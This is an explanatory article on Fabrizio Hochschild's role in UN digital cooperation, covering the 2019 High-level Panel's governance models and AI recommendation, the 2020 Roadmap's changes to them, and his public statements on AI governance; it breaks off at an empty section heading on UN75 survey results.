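# Fabrizio Hochschild on UN Digital Cooperation and Global AI Governance

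## Who is Fabrizio Hochschild, and what was his part in the UN's digital panel?

Fabrizio Hochschild Drummond is a Chilean former United Nations (UN) official who worked on technology policy for Secretary-General António Guterres from 2017. The Secretary-General heads the UN's staff and can convene governments, companies and experts, but cannot bind the UN's 193 member states. Hochschild is mostly associated with "digital cooperation", a term used in *The Age of Digital Interdependence* (2019) for ways of working together on the social, ethical, legal and economic effects of digital technology. The report came from the High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation (the 2019 Panel), a group of outside experts that Guterres appointed. Hochschild led the follow-up to the report, which produced Guterres's Roadmap for Digital Cooperation in June 2020. In January 2021 the UN announced, in *Secretary-General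 Appoints Fabrizio Hochschild Drummond of Chile as Envoy on Technology*, that he would be its first tech envoy.

The executive directors, Amandeep Singh Gill and Jovan Kurbalija, ran the 2019 Panel. Hochschild's role is easy to confuse with theirs because he spoke publicly about the Panel while it was at work and took over its recommendations afterwards.

### Career before the technology work

Hochschild, an Oxford graduate born in 1963, went to Darfur in Sudan in 1987 as a volunteer forester and joined the UN's refugee agency there, according to GESDA's later biography, *Fabrizio Hochschild*. The UN dates his service from 1988. He was later posted to Jerusalem, Bosnia, Timor-Leste, Serbia and Tanzania, among other places. He ran field operations for the UN human rights office from 2005 to 2009, and then the division that handled personnel for UN field missions.

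From 2013 to 2016, he led the UN's agencies in Colombia as Resident Coordinator while the government negotiated peace with the FARC guerrillas. Sales (2013), in *Confidentiality essential to Colombia peace process*, reported that Hochschild publicly defended keeping the talks confidential. The coordinator's office also backed a women's peace summit in 2013, which the UN (2020) described as an effort to include women in the negotiations. In 2016 he helped prepare a UN summit on refugees and migrants, and in July he became a deputy head of the peacekeeping mission in the Central African Republic.

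None of these was a technology post. In December 2016 Guterres chose him as Assistant Secretary-General for Strategic Coordination, to keep the UN's political, peacekeeping, development, humanitarian and human rights work consistent. An Assistant Secretary-General ranks just below an Under-Secretary-General, the usual rank for heads of large UN departments. The notice of his appointment contains nothing about technology. It probably became part of his work because it affected every area he was supposed to coordinate.

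### The quarrel he inherited

Multilateral cooperation is between governments, while multi-stakeholder cooperation also includes companies, civil society, academics and the technical bodies that keep the internet working. UN members had disagreed about which approach should govern the internet since 2003, when a world summit on the information society met in Geneva. China wanted governments to lead, and the United States wanted the private sector to. Wolfgang Kleinwächter, a professor and internet governance specialist, recalled in CircleID (2018) that the dispute nearly made the summit fail, and that the two sides could agree only to ask the then Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, for a working group.

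The group's 40 members came from inside and outside government, and they rejected the idea that the internet needs a single leader. Governments accepted their formula at the summit's second phase, in Tunis in 2005, and created the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), an annual meeting open to all these groups that takes no binding decisions. But governments also wrote into the Tunis text that authority over internet policy is a sovereign right of states. The dispute therefore continued, and in January 2018 another UN working group gave up trying to resolve it after four years without consensus.

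Guterres favored multi-stakeholder approaches. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2018, he said that only they would bring progress. He disclaimed any leading role for the UN and offered it as a platform where the different parties could meet. That promise helps explain why the next two initiatives were so modest.

### The Strategy on New Technologies

In September 2018 Guterres published a Strategy on New Technologies for the UN system's internal use. It covers biotechnology, material sciences and robotics as well as digital technologies such as AI. According to the UN (2018), the strategy was meant to define how UN bodies would support the use of these technologies to achieve the Sustainable Development Goals, member states' targets for 2030, and help keep the technologies in line with the UN Charter, human rights and international law.

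Guterres laid down five principles for the UN's own conduct:

1. Protect and promote global values, meaning those of the Charter and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.
2. Foster inclusion and transparency, so that governments, businesses and civil society can make choices about technology together.
3. Work in partnership, above all with the private sector, which was driving much of the progress.
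4. Build on existing capabilities and mandates.
5. Be humble and keep learning, since many in industry, and some governments, did not see the UN as an obvious body to talk to.

Member states give the UN its mandates. Under the fourth principle, Guterres stated that work on new technologies was part of carrying out existing mandates and "not a new mandate". On that reading, he could start without asking governments for new authority, but he also could not claim much authority.

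The four commitments were more practical. Guterres promised to deepen the UN's own knowledge through staff training, recruitment and an innovation lab in his office. He would increase outreach and advocacy, and might appoint a technology envoy once the 2019 Panel had finished. He would support dialogue on norms and frameworks for cooperation, starting with the Panel and making better use of forums such as the IGF. Finally, UN teams would help governments write their own technology laws and strategies.

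In the Strategy's section on oversight, Guterres gave the job of coordinating its implementation to a planning unit in his office, led by the Assistant Secretary-General for Strategic Coordination. The text does not name Hochschild, but he held that post, so it is safe to call him the official in charge of carrying the Strategy out. Calling him its author would be a guess, because Guterres credited a small New Technology Reference Group with an integral part in the design and did not list its members.

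He did describe the implementation himself, in a December 2018 article in the UN's magazine, the *UN Chronicle* (UN, 2018). Officials had broken the four commitments into 24 action points, and an internal working group had twelve months to deliver them. The points included technology training for staff and member states, hiring from outside, and new criteria that would reward innovation when senior staff were judged.

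Daniel Forti, an analyst at the International Peace Institute, reviewed the Strategy in the Global Observatory. He liked its case for collective action and its openness to ideas from people outside government, but was surprised that it paid so little attention to the digital divide, the gap between people with and without affordable internet access. He also could not tell what part the UN's own information technology office would play, or how the plan fitted the management reforms then under way. Both questions bore directly on Hochschild's job, because a coordinator was meant to fit such things together. Forti thought the hardest task would be getting countries to agree on principles at all, and he looked partly to the 2019 Panel for that.

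### How Guterres set up the 2019 Panel

Guterres announced the Panel on 12 July 2018, two months before the release of the Strategy in which he promised to launch it. The announcement followed about a year of consultations between his team, more than 120 member states, industry and civil society, as UN News reported in *UN chief pushes for greater benefits from new technology*. Hochschild worked in Guterres's office throughout that year and may well have taken part, but UN News did not name anyone involved.

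The philanthropist Melinda Gates and Jack Ma, founder of the Chinese company Alibaba, co-chaired the 20-member Panel. Intellectual Property Watch's *UN Launches High-Level Panel On Digital Cooperation* (2018) reprinted the full list of members, which included serving ministers from Botswana, Norway, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, the internet pioneer Vint Cerf, the Nobel laureate economist Jean Tirole, and several young entrepreneurs and campaigners. All served in a personal capacity. Kleinwächter told Ermert (2018), in *UN Panel Starts Consultations On Digital Cooperation*, that he thought the Panel would have been more truly multi-stakeholder with more people from the technical community and civil society.

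The Panel's terms of reference appear in the Internet Governance Forum's *Annexes* (2019), which reproduces the annexes to the Panel's report. The members had nine months to identify good practices and gaps, raise awareness of digital technology's effects on society, and recommend "effective, inclusive, accountable systems of digital cooperation". They also had to avoid duplicating existing forums and respect the prerogatives of states, industry and the technical community. In the UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation's *Fact Sheet*, the organisers went further and promised that the Panel would not seek new structures or treaties, and Kurbalija repeated this at an online town hall on 1 October 2018. The organisers said the word "cooperation" was meant to discourage governments from treating every issue as a contest, because trade disputes and distrust were hurting international talks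 on digital issues.

Gill and Kurbalija sat on the Panel by virtue of their posts and ran its secretariat from New York and Geneva. Gill was an Indian diplomat who had represented his country at the Conference on Disarmament and was then chairing UN expert talks on autonomous weapons. The annexes list thirteen people in the secretariat, three of them interns, and Hochschild is not among them. The money came from donors outside the regular UN budget, including private foundations and the governments of China, Norway, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates.

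The Panel met in person in New York in September 2018, in Geneva in January 2019 and again that April. Between meetings, its members and staff held town halls, visited capitals and technology hubs, and collected 167 written submissions. By their own count, they engaged with over 4,000 people from 104 states. Of the roughly 1,200 core participants they analysed, 40% were women, 3% were under 30, and 39% came from North America and Europe. They acknowledged a skew towards male and Western voices. Gates and Ma delivered the report on 10 June 2019, eleven months after the launch but within nine months of the first meeting.

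### What Hochschild did while the Panel worked

On 18 October 2018, Hochschild briefed member states in New York on the Strategy, the innovation lab and the Panel's planned report, according to the IISD (2018), a research institute that follows UN negotiations. In the debate that followed, Switzerland welcomed the Panel, and Norway thought it could help make the approach to technology more systematic. India asked for a serious discussion of what international governance might be needed in certain areas.

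A month later he closed the IGF's annual meeting in Paris. He called himself a newcomer, at only his second IGF, and invited everyone present to contribute to the Panel's discussions (Hochschild (2018), in *IGF 2018 Closing Speech by UN ASG Fabrizio Hochschild*). He also objected to setting multilateral and multi-stakeholder cooperation against each other, arguing that multilateral work was increasingly multi-stakeholder and giving the Paris climate agreement as an example. The Panel took a similar position in its report. It wanted to strengthen multilateral cooperation and add multi-stakeholder cooperation to it. This is weak evidence of his influence, however, because Guterres had been saying much the same since Munich and several Panel members had spent their careers in multi-stakeholder bodies.

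In January 2019 Hochschild attended the Panel's Geneva meeting and, that same week, a meeting of the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, a separate expert group on cyber conflict. UN News, in *UN chief urges top digital tech panel to come up with 'bold, innovative ideas'* (2019), quoted him as saying that Guterres believed digital technology ranked with climate change and inequality among the main issues of the time. The IISD (2019) added that he supported an international mechanism to stop digital flashpoints from escalating. The two accounts show him speaking for the Secretary-General at a Panel meeting but don't show him drafting recommendations.

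Claire Messina, the secretariat's deputy executive director, told a Geneva audience on 25 January that Guterres had given clear guidelines for the report and had encouraged the Panel's members to be frank and bold (Digital Watch's *De-briefing on UN Digital Cooperation Panel and Global Commission on Stability* (2019)). She added that the members were independent and would decide what went into the report, and that Guterres would then decide on the follow-up. His office could therefore give the Panel guidance, and Hochschild may have helped with this, but others did the drafting and testing. When the Panel tried out its draft governance models on 11 April 2019, at a workshop that the ITU listed as *Road-testing Governance models with the Secretary-General's High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation* (2019), the secretariat ran the session and Kurbalija spoke.

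### The April 2019 appointment

On 18 April, a week after that workshop, Guterres promoted Hochschild to Under-Secretary-General and made him Special Adviser on preparations for the UN's 75th anniversary in 2020. Volker Türk, an Austrian official, would take over strategic coordination in July (UN's *Mr. Volker Türk of Austria* (2019)). The announcement of Hochschild's appointment, the UN's *Mr. Fabrizio Hochschild Drummond of Chile* (2019), is mostly about the anniversary programme, known as UN75. He was to consult civil society, young people, academics and companies, develop themes and events, and support governments' talks about the commemoration.

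One sentence near the end also gave him the digital work. He would "continue to support the Secretary-General on issues related to frontier technologies" to ensure follow-up to the 2019 Panel. By writing "continue", the UN confirmed that technology had already been part of his job. Oddly, Guterres settled who would handle the Panel's recommendations more than seven weeks before he received them. The Panel then suggested using the anniversary to launch a global commitment on digital cooperation, which tied both parts of Hochschild's new post to the same anniversary.

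Gill stayed with the secretariat until August 2019, according to the Graduate Institute in Geneva, where he later worked. After the report came out, more than 100 governments and organisations sent in comments or volunteered to help, and Hochschild's office was responsible for coordinating them, according to the UN's *High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation* page. When he became tech envoy, the civil society network APC credited him with "supporting and following up on" the Panel's work, which is about right. He led the UN's work on digital cooperation from 2019 to 2021, according to his GESDA biography. That is a fair description of the follow-up, but the Panel's members and the secretariat under Gill and Kurbalija produced the report.

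## What did the Panel propose, and what did the 2020 Roadmap keep?

The 2019 Panel proposed three models for organising digital cooperation and did not choose among them. It also made recommendations on internet access, human rights, AI and security. A year later, Guterres kept most of these subjects in his Roadmap but promised less. He backed improvements to the IGF, left the other two models open, and responded to the AI recommendation with a plan for an advisory body.

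### The six gaps

In 2015 the UN counted 680 mechanisms related to digital cooperation, and by 2019 there were more than a thousand. The UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation thought the ones that handle technical matters mostly worked well. It was more worried about social, economic and ethical problems, such as deciding when a conversation on social media becomes incitement to violence. Here it found six gaps:

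1. Digital issues were low on many political agendas. No Secretary-General had opened the IGF in person until 2018.
2. Technical and standards bodies often left out small and developing countries, women, indigenous communities and others. Even with an invitation, these groups could lack the capacity to take part properly.
3. Forums overlapped so much that small organisations and poorer countries had no simple place to start.
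4. Separate institutions handled different sides of the same issue. With data, for example, one body might look at technical standards, another at trade and another at human rights.
5. Policymakers lacked reliable evidence. Estimates of the yearly cost of cybercrime ran from $600 billion to $6 trillion, and estimates of the AI market in 2025 from $60 billion to $17 trillion.
6. Governments, companies and civil society often did not trust each other enough to work together.

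One of the complaints was overlap, and any new body risked adding to it. This is probably why all three models rely heavily on existing organisations and give the UN only a light coordinating role.

### The three models

IGF Plus would add new parts to the IGF, which already had a network of 114 national, regional and youth forums. An Advisory Group, appointed by the Secretary-General for three-year terms, would prepare the annual meeting and choose a few policy issues to focus on. A Cooperation Accelerator would find institutions and coalitions working on the same problem and bring them together. A Policy Incubator would take requests to look at possible gaps in regulation. It would first check whether existing rules could fill the gap and, if they couldn't, form a group of interested parties to draft a proposal for governments or other decision-making bodies. An Observatory and Help Desk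 would follow trends, collect good practice and pass on requests for help, for example with drafting a law, to an organisation that could provide it. The Panel also wanted a dedicated trust fund and a secretariat linked to the Secretary-General's office.

The distributed co-governance architecture copies how engineers run the technical side of the internet, where groups such as the Internet Engineering Task Force develop voluntary standards in open working groups. People concerned about an issue could form a temporary "digital cooperation network", govern it themselves and write voluntary norms. Permanent support platforms would host these networks, provide resources and help find participants, but would not get involved in the content. A "network of networks" would loosely coordinate the networks and platforms. It would also organise an annual forum, a research cooperative and an exchange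 where communities could find norms to use. Volunteers would bring issues to the forum and encourage people to form new networks to deal with them.

The Digital Commons Architecture borrows from international arrangements for space, the climate and the sea, where states have agreed to treat certain things as a shared responsibility. The work would happen in tracks, such as using AI in health or designing an ethics certificate for new technology. Each track would have a lead organisation, which could be a UN agency, an industry or academic consortium, or a multi-stakeholder forum. Working groups would run projects and report what they learned to an annual meeting, which would turn the lessons into guidance. A small secretariat inside the UN would support the meeting. Voluntary contributions would fund the system, perhaps with membership fees for companies.

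The Panel's members did not agree on the shape, functions or operation of these models, and offered them as options for wider consultation. Some had suggested that strengthening existing agencies would deal with many of the problems. When Kurbalija presented the report to a European audience, someone asked whether the IGF might become a decision-making body, and he replied that this remained to be seen (Digital Watch's *Digital cooperation* (2019)). He added that the Panel had discussed funding for its proposals but had made no specific recommendation on it. He thought the help desk would be the easiest part to start with.

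### The AI recommendation

In Recommendation 3C, the UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation asked designers of autonomous intelligent systems to make sure that people can explain the systems' decisions and are accountable for how the systems are used. The Panel wanted audits and certification schemes to check AI systems against engineering and ethical standards, which governments and other stakeholders should help develop. It wrote that "life and death decisions should not be delegated to machines" and supported Guterres's call for a ban on weapons that can kill without human involvement. It also asked for more cooperation on applying principles such as transparency and non-bias in different social settings.

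The Panel argued for accountability on legal grounds. Legal systems assume that a person is behind every decision, so someone who builds or uses an autonomous system might escape responsibility by blaming the machine. The Panel thought liability could fall on the developers, on whoever chose the training data, or on whoever deployed the system, depending on the case. It wanted people to have a real chance to appeal when AI affects their rights or their social and economic opportunities. But the recommendation itself did not name an auditor or set a test for an adequate explanation, so someone would still have to write the standards.

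### Illustration: an audit standard in each model

Suppose a consumer group wants independent auditors to examine AI systems that decide loan applications (this example is not from the Panel). The auditors would check whether the bank can explain each refusal and whether the system makes more mistakes about some groups than others.

Under IGF Plus, the consumer group takes the idea to the Policy Incubator. The Incubator's members check existing banking law, data protection law and engineering standards, and decide that none covers the problem. They then form a policy group of, say, finance ministries, banks, AI companies and consumer groups to draft the standard. The Advisory Group might make AI audits a focus of the next annual meeting. A national bank regulator can adopt the draft, and the Incubator later asks the regulator how well it works. If the regulator isn't interested, nothing more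 happens, because the Panel wanted the Incubator to work without making legally binding decisions.

In the distributed model, the consumer group can form a network with auditors, engineers and willing regulators without asking anyone's permission. A professional engineering association might act as the support platform. The network drafts the standard and a plan for implementing it, then offers both through the norm exchange. A bank could adopt the standard voluntarily, or a parliament could copy it into law and add penalties, which the network has no authority to impose.

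Under the Digital Commons route, a track on AI in lending, perhaps led by a UN agency, might first test audits at several banks in different countries, then draft the standard from the results. Participants at the annual meeting discuss the draft and issue guidance. Governments can take this guidance to a forum that makes binding rules, and banks can apply it themselves. At a later meeting, participants review reports on how the guidance worked. They can criticise a bank that ignored it, but the meeting makes no rules and so cannot punish the bank.

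The models therefore differ mainly in who starts the work and how the drafters learn what to write. None of them can force an unwilling bank to accept an audit. The Panel acknowledged that only governments can make laws, and its organisers had promised at the start not to seek new structures or treaties.

### How Hochschild's office ran the follow-up

In Recommendation 5A, the Panel asked Guterres to hold an "agile and open consultation process" on new mechanisms, with the three models as a starting point. It suggested a "Global Commitment for Digital Cooperation" in time for the UN's 75th anniversary and noted that he might appoint a tech envoy.

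Hochschild's team first emailed more than 400 stakeholders to ask how they wanted to take the recommendations forward. It also briefed groups of developing countries and worked with a group of interested governments that Mexico, Singapore and Finland had set up. According to the UN summary of the feedback, more than 80 bodies had replied in writing by late 2019. The number later passed 100. Hochschild (2020), in *Progress made in the implementation of and follow-up to the outcomes...*, put the number of stakeholders contacted at over 500. Guterres counted member states separately from "over 300 entities and organizations", which gives about the same total.

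The team then set up eight virtual roundtables, on connectivity, digital public goods, inclusion and data, help desks, human rights, AI, trust and security, and the three models. Each was to have three "Champions", one of them from the UN, and 10 to 20 "Key Constituents" from different regions. The roundtables' first job, in December 2019, was to agree on an outcome they could realistically reach by the UN General Assembly's session in autumn 2020. They also had to set milestones and identify who was missing from the discussion. Their conclusions would feed into the Roadmap.

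The AI group included UN Global Pulse (the UN's data innovation initiative), Microsoft and OpenAI (Cheney, 2020, *UN outlines plan to unite isolated digitalization efforts*). Amnesty International and the digital rights organisation Access Now joined the human rights group. French and British representatives wanted to know more about how the UN had appointed the Champions, according to Digital Watch's *Internet governance and digital cooperation*. The UN explained that it picked them from organisations that had volunteered, based on experience, earlier engagement with the Panel, and a spread of regions and sectors.

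In the written replies, almost everyone liked the proposals on internet access and training. Larger countries resisted the political commitments on security and on digital cooperation. Many smaller states wanted to pursue the governance proposals but were reluctant to confront a major power over them. Hochschild's team thought this might be a sign of "multilateralism fatigue". Respondents generally agreed that AI development should be ethical and human-centred. Some warned that companies could test risky systems on vulnerable people or in poorer countries, and others complained that rich countries dominated the debate about regulation.

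European governments and organisations sent comments through EuroDIG, a regional forum on internet governance. Carvell (2019), in *Main conclusions of EuroDIG's stakeholder consultation*, reported strong support for the Panel's attention to AI, but several respondents wanted to wait for work under way in the EU, the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and elsewhere before making detailed plans for audits and certification. No respondents supported the distributed or commons models, and some rejected them as needless duplication. Most also doubted the need for help desks, which Kurbalija had expected to be the easy part. Respondents preferred IGF Plus, and several insisted that the IGF should remain a place for discussion, without negotiations.

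### What Guterres kept, changed and dropped

Guterres presented the Roadmap on 11 June 2020. Its eight areas of action closely match the eight roundtables, but he changed many of the proposals within them. The table compares the Panel's recommendations with the action points in the UN Secretary-General's *Road map for digital cooperation* (2020).

| What the Panel recommended | What Guterres did with it |
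|---|---|
| Affordable internet access for every adult by 2030, with digital health and financial services | Kept the date and extended the goal to every person; planned a group of investors to look for funding |
| A platform for sharing digital public goods, such as open-source software and open data | Kept it, and backed the new Digital Public Goods Alliance |
| Policies and measurements for digital inclusion | Kept both, adding a coalition and annual scorecards |
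| Regional and global help desks | Replaced them with a training network that could also direct requests for help |
| A review of how human rights law applies to new technology | Narrowed it to UN guidance on checking the human rights effects of technology |
| Explainable and accountable AI, with audits and certification | Proposed an advisory body instead, with no audit or certification scheme |
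| A Global Commitment on Digital Trust and Security | Reduced it to talks on "whether and how" to pursue a statement by member states |
| A choice among three models, and a Global Commitment for Digital Cooperation | Backed changes to the IGF and continued consultations; left the Commitment out of the action points |
| A possible tech envoy | Kept it, and said he would appoint one in 2021 |

The weakest promises are on security and on the global commitments, where larger countries had objected. Guterres also added material on the COVID-19 pandemic throughout and covered the environmental effects of technology, which the Panel's report had left out, to the disappointment of some of the Europeans.

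Guterres was cautious about the three models. He wrote that there "appears to be momentum" for IGF Plus, but that some people wanted to keep examining the other two for features that might complement it. Member states were considering a trial of the distributed model at national or regional level. Hochschild told a UN commission that month that, despite substantial support for IGF Plus, consultations had to continue so that developing countries would have an adequate say. This was a reasonable answer to anyone who wanted a quick decision, especially since much of the recorded support for IGF Plus was European.

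Guterres said he intended to make several changes to the IGF "as appropriate", including a shorter agenda, sessions for ministers or parliamentarians, closer links with regional forums and a better fundraising strategy. He did not name the Cooperation Accelerator or the Policy Incubator among these changes. Part of the Incubator's job went to a proposed "strategic and empowered" high-level body, which would deal with urgent issues and pass the IGF's recommendations to organisations that can make decisions.

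### The proposed advisory body on AI

Guterres's analysis of AI started with a lack of international coordination. Developing countries were largely absent from the main forums, and no common platform brought together the more than 160 existing sets of AI ethics and governance principles. Public authorities also needed more expertise to oversee the technology. The Panel had identified similar problems with inclusion, overlap and capacity in digital cooperation more broadly.

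To deal with them, the UN Secretary-General announced that he intended to establish "a multi-stakeholder advisory body on global artificial intelligence cooperation". It would advise him and the international community on AI that is "trustworthy, human-rights based, safe and sustainable and promotes peace". Its members would be member states, relevant UN bodies, interested companies, academic institutions and civil society groups.

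The body's only definite function was to give guidance. Guterres wrote that it "could" also be a forum for sharing good practice and exchanging views on AI standards and compliance, as long as it took existing mandates into account. It could also help publicise the work of other UN bodies. In the illustration above, its members could compare audit standards for lending systems and recommend one, but they couldn't certify a system or inspect a bank.

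This is considerably weaker than Recommendation 3C. Guterres quoted the Panel's text in a footnote and agreed that machines should not make life and death decisions, noting that governments were already discussing autonomous weapons under an existing treaty. But his action points on AI do not include explainability or audits. Judging by the European replies, one reason may be that many governments wanted to finish their own work first. An advisory body also required much less agreement than a certification scheme.

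### Criticism from outside the UN

The Internet Society, a non-profit with close ties to the internet's technical community, supported the Panel's work from the beginning but objected to a lack of transparency in its composition and asked for a clearer mandate. Others who replied to Hochschild's team questioned whether IGF Plus could have both multilateral and multi-stakeholder legitimacy. A forum that tried to be both might have to make bad compromises in negotiations and do neither job well.

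The high-level body for the IGF caused the largest public protest. Parminder (2021), in *Big Tech governing Big Tech*, announced an open letter from 16 civil society networks and organisations asking Guterres to shelve it. More than 170 groups joined, according to IT for Change's *Over 170 Civil Society Groups Worldwide Oppose Plans for a Big Tech Dominated Body*. They feared that it would become the top body for global digital policy and that large technology companies would control it because private money would pay for it. In the letter, which appears in Brave New Europe's *Civil Society Groups Oppose Plans for a Big Tech Dominated Body*, they also argued that the plan contradicted the outcomes of the World Summit on the Information Society, where governments had claimed internet policy as their sovereign right.

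The Roadmap supports only part of this. Guterres gave the new body no power to make decisions, and he asked for a fundraising strategy for the IGF as a whole without mentioning private funding for the body. The warning about money must therefore be based on later plans for the body or on inference. But a small group that chooses which recommendations to pass on can have a lot of influence without formal power, and technology companies already had seats in the roundtables. EuroDIG later consulted European stakeholders separately on the question. Civil society was also divided. In a letter to Guterres published by APC, a coalition congratulated him on the Roadmap and promised to help carry it out.

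Anita Gurumurthy of IT for Change, an Indian organisation, objected more broadly, calling the power of transnational digital companies the Roadmap's "blind-spot" and complaining that its proposals contained no clear binding mechanisms. She is right about the mechanisms, but her criticism on corporate power is a little too strong. Guterres did write that social media's business model encourages companies to collect personal data, and that changes to the model would have to be considered. His action points were milder, asking technology leaders to acknowledge publicly that privacy and other human rights need protecting, and to take clear action in their own companies to protect them.

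## What has Hochschild said about governing technology and AI?

The Roadmap was Guterres's document, so it is a poor guide to Hochschild's own views. The better sources are a small number of articles, speeches and interviews he gave or wrote between 2018 and January 2021. They show that he worried mostly about unequal access to the internet, rivalry between major powers, and how little anyone understood the effects of new technology. Only one interview and one speech were wholly about AI, both after the Roadmap came out. Even these are not purely personal, because a UN official of his rank usually speaks for the Secretary-General.

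### The 2018 article

In his December 2018 article for the United Nations magazine, Hochschild wrote that people had some idea of which inventions were coming but "much less understanding of what they imply for humanity". He expected virtually everyone to be online by 2030. He also expected big data, machine learning and AI to replace human agency in tasks from driving to warfare and police surveillance. He was much less sure how these changes would affect human rights, the economy, people's minds, or the relationship between citizens and the state.

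Most of his examples of harm came from social media, such as its role in spreading ethnic hatred in Myanmar. On AI, he mainly listed unknowns, including its effects on children's job prospects, war and personal agency in politics. He described the historian Yuval Harari's argument that algorithms will make the idea of free will obsolete, and liberalism with it. He then gave many technologists' reply, that new technology can solve any problem it creates, but did not take a side.

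Hochschild thought policy had kept up with technology better when governments ran the big programmes, as they did with nuclear energy and space. He pointed to the 1967 Outer Space Treaty and to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose statute governments approved in 1956. This overstates how well policy kept up in the earlier period, since the statute came eleven years after Hiroshima. But governments knew what their own laboratories were building, whereas private companies now do most of the inventing.

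Hochschild asked the UN to first understand new technology better, then use it for the Sustainable Development Goals and limit malicious use and unintended harm. He wanted the UN to help governments make technology work for everyone, especially the people it could be used against.

### Access, rivalry and privacy

In Geneva in January 2019, Hochschild backed a mechanism to stop digital flashpoints from escalating. The IISD's account gives no details of who would run it or what would count as a flashpoint. Hochschild also said that the digital sphere "amplifies existing inequalities", and mentioned the lack of internet access in the poorest countries and the gap between women and men.

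Hochschild was clearest about regulation in *Digital Cooperation – An Opportunity to Advance Sustainable Development*, an essay for a journal of the Konrad Adenauer Foundation (KAS), a German political foundation. He wrote it after the November 2019 meeting of the IGF and before the Roadmap. He argued that digital technologies had developed with "minimal to no governance" because people often treated regulation as a threat to innovation. Some companies had filled the gap with their own rules, but he thought this left less accountability than regulation by public authorities or elected officials. He wanted governments and companies to develop new governance models together, but did not explain who should decide when they disagree.

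The essay is mostly about digital technology in general, but Hochschild asked for human rights standards and global safeguards for AI, autonomous weapons and biometric sensors. He also gave two examples of bias: software that detects skin cancer less well on dark skin, and speech recognition that fails with some accents. Both appear in his summary of the 2019 Panel's recommendations, so they are weaker evidence of his own priorities.

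In February 2020 Hochschild told The Astana Times, in *International cooperation needed for secure, free digital world, says UN Special Advisor* (2020), that the internet had to stay "free and open and universal". He feared that superpower rivalry would split it. He called new technologies an amplifier that could speed up medical diagnosis but also spread hate speech. He said 10% fewer women than men were online globally, and that the gap was 30% or 40% in many developing countries. He did not think companies would close the gap if governments left them to "do their own thing", and he wanted public policies for inclusion.

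The pandemic made him more worried about privacy. Hochschild (2020), *Progress made in the implementation of and follow-up to the outcomes*, contains his draft talking points for a UN commission on science and technology that the trade and development body UNCTAD hosted online from 10 to 12 June. They were for 12 June, because he wrote that Guterres had presented the Roadmap "yesterday". He was particularly concerned about governments and others constantly monitoring people's location and personal data to trace infections. He thought global cooperation was necessary to beat the virus without badly compromising privacy and free speech. He mentioned AI only in the name of one of the roundtables. He may have said something slightly different from the draft on the day.

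He was more emphatic about internet access. Cheney reported that, at the Roadmap's launch, he said COVID-19 showed the need to make universal connectivity the world's first, second and third priorities. He complained that existing efforts were isolated and often too small. In a follow-up interview he cited a World Bank estimate that universal, affordable, good-quality access across Africa by 2030 would cost $100 billion. He said people needed skills, reliable energy and suitable regulation as well as cables and masts. He also wanted more money for anonymised data on different groups, to check whether new connections mainly benefited people who were already better off.

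### What he said about AI in 2020

KAS and the University of Strathclyde interviewed Hochschild about AI governance some time after the Roadmap. He described international efforts as "somewhat fragmented" and said they included too few developing countries. He presented Guterres's proposed advisory body as a way to connect these efforts.

Asked whether a global standard or certification scheme would increase trust in AI, Hochschild said standards were very important, but regulators, developers and users would first have to agree on what "trustworthy" AI means. On whether governments need special rules when they use AI in public services, he said accountability mechanisms mostly belong to national institutions, and the UN could help countries compare and share them. He noted that the UN had promoted international accountability on disarmament and conflict diamonds, and could do the same for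 AI if member states supported it.

The interviewers also asked how to divide responsibility among the companies in an AI supply chain when the systems keep changing. Hochschild replied that countries should share best practices and bring good minds together, which doesn't really answer the question. He had no mandate to propose rules, so he may not have been able to say much more.

His fullest statement came in December 2020, in a speech to a forum on AI governance at Tsinghua University in Beijing (Hochschild (2020), in *Opening Remarks by Mr. Fabrizio Hochschild*). The Chinese broadcaster CGTN published an edited version a few days later as *How to maximize the benefits of AI while curtailing potential risks?* He started with the benefits, including AI's use in tracking COVID-19 and developing vaccines. Then he went through the dangers:

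- AI predictions can fail in unusual conditions. Online retailers' systems had not anticipated how people would behave in the pandemic, and this disrupted supply and demand.
- Companies and campaigns can use predictions to manipulate consumers and voters.
- Attackers can use AI for more sophisticated cyberattacks, and autonomous weapons could commit crimes "with no easily traceable perpetrator".
- Governments can use AI for mass surveillance to suppress opponents, and companies can use it for profit.
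- Algorithms trained on biased data can make access to jobs, justice and finance more unequal.

Hochschild wanted an international framework for cooperation on AI and its governance, because no country or company could write adequate guidelines alone. The UN would bring everyone together. Most of the obstacles he named involved inequality. Poorer countries were adopting AI much more slowly and had little say in existing initiatives. Their data was often incomplete, so common rules on sharing data could exclude them. They also depended on foreign tools and often could not see how others used their data. He mentioned ethical principles, technical standards, non-binding rules, regulation and taxation as possible forms of governance, without choosing among them.

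The speech sounds more like Hochschild's own opinion where it goes beyond standards and bans. He also wanted to reward good uses of AI and "stigmatize" harmful ones, as he said scientists already did with certain kinds of nuclear and biochemical research. He said "I believe we should consider" a sort of Hippocratic oath for AI researchers, who would promise to put humans first and do no harm. He took the idea from Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and from the 2019 Panel.

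An oath would be easy to introduce, but it would probably be weak by itself. AI researchers don't need a licence to work, so they couldn't lose one for breaking the oath, as doctors can for seriously breaking their profession's rules. Stigma may also be weak by itself. Governments both disapproved of biological weapons and banned them by treaty, so it is hard to know how much the disapproval would have achieved alone.

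None of these texts addresses advanced-AI risk, meaning the risk from systems that surpass human abilities or escape human control. The idea was well known by then, and Tegmark had written a popular book about it. Hochschild came closest when he discussed autonomous weapons and in his 2018 remark about machines replacing human agency, but his concern there was what people hand over to machines. At Tsinghua, he said AI had more potential to empower and disrupt than any other emerging technology and was advancing faster than people's ability to understand its impact. Both statements are consistent with worry about loss of control, but he didn't draw that conclusion.

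### How UN75 collected opinions

During 2020 Hochschild also led UN75's public consultation. He had planned to hold most of it in person, in places such as classrooms, parliaments and refugee camps, but the pandemic forced his team to switch to digital, as he told Lieberman (2020), in *Q&A*. His office's final report, the United Nations' *Shaping Our Future Together* (2021), puts the number of participants at over 1.5 million. The office used five methods:

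1. A one-minute survey in 64 languages, open to anyone. More than 1.3 million people answered it.
2. Dialogues that anyone could organise. Organisers registered over 3,500 and sent in more than 1,200 summaries.
3. Opinion polls with representative samples. Edelman Intelligence polled 35,777 people in 36 mainly developing countries, and the Pew Research Center polled 14,276 in 14 advanced economies.
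4. An analysis of traditional and social media in 70 countries.
5. A review of academic and policy research in the UN's six official languages.

### What people said about technology

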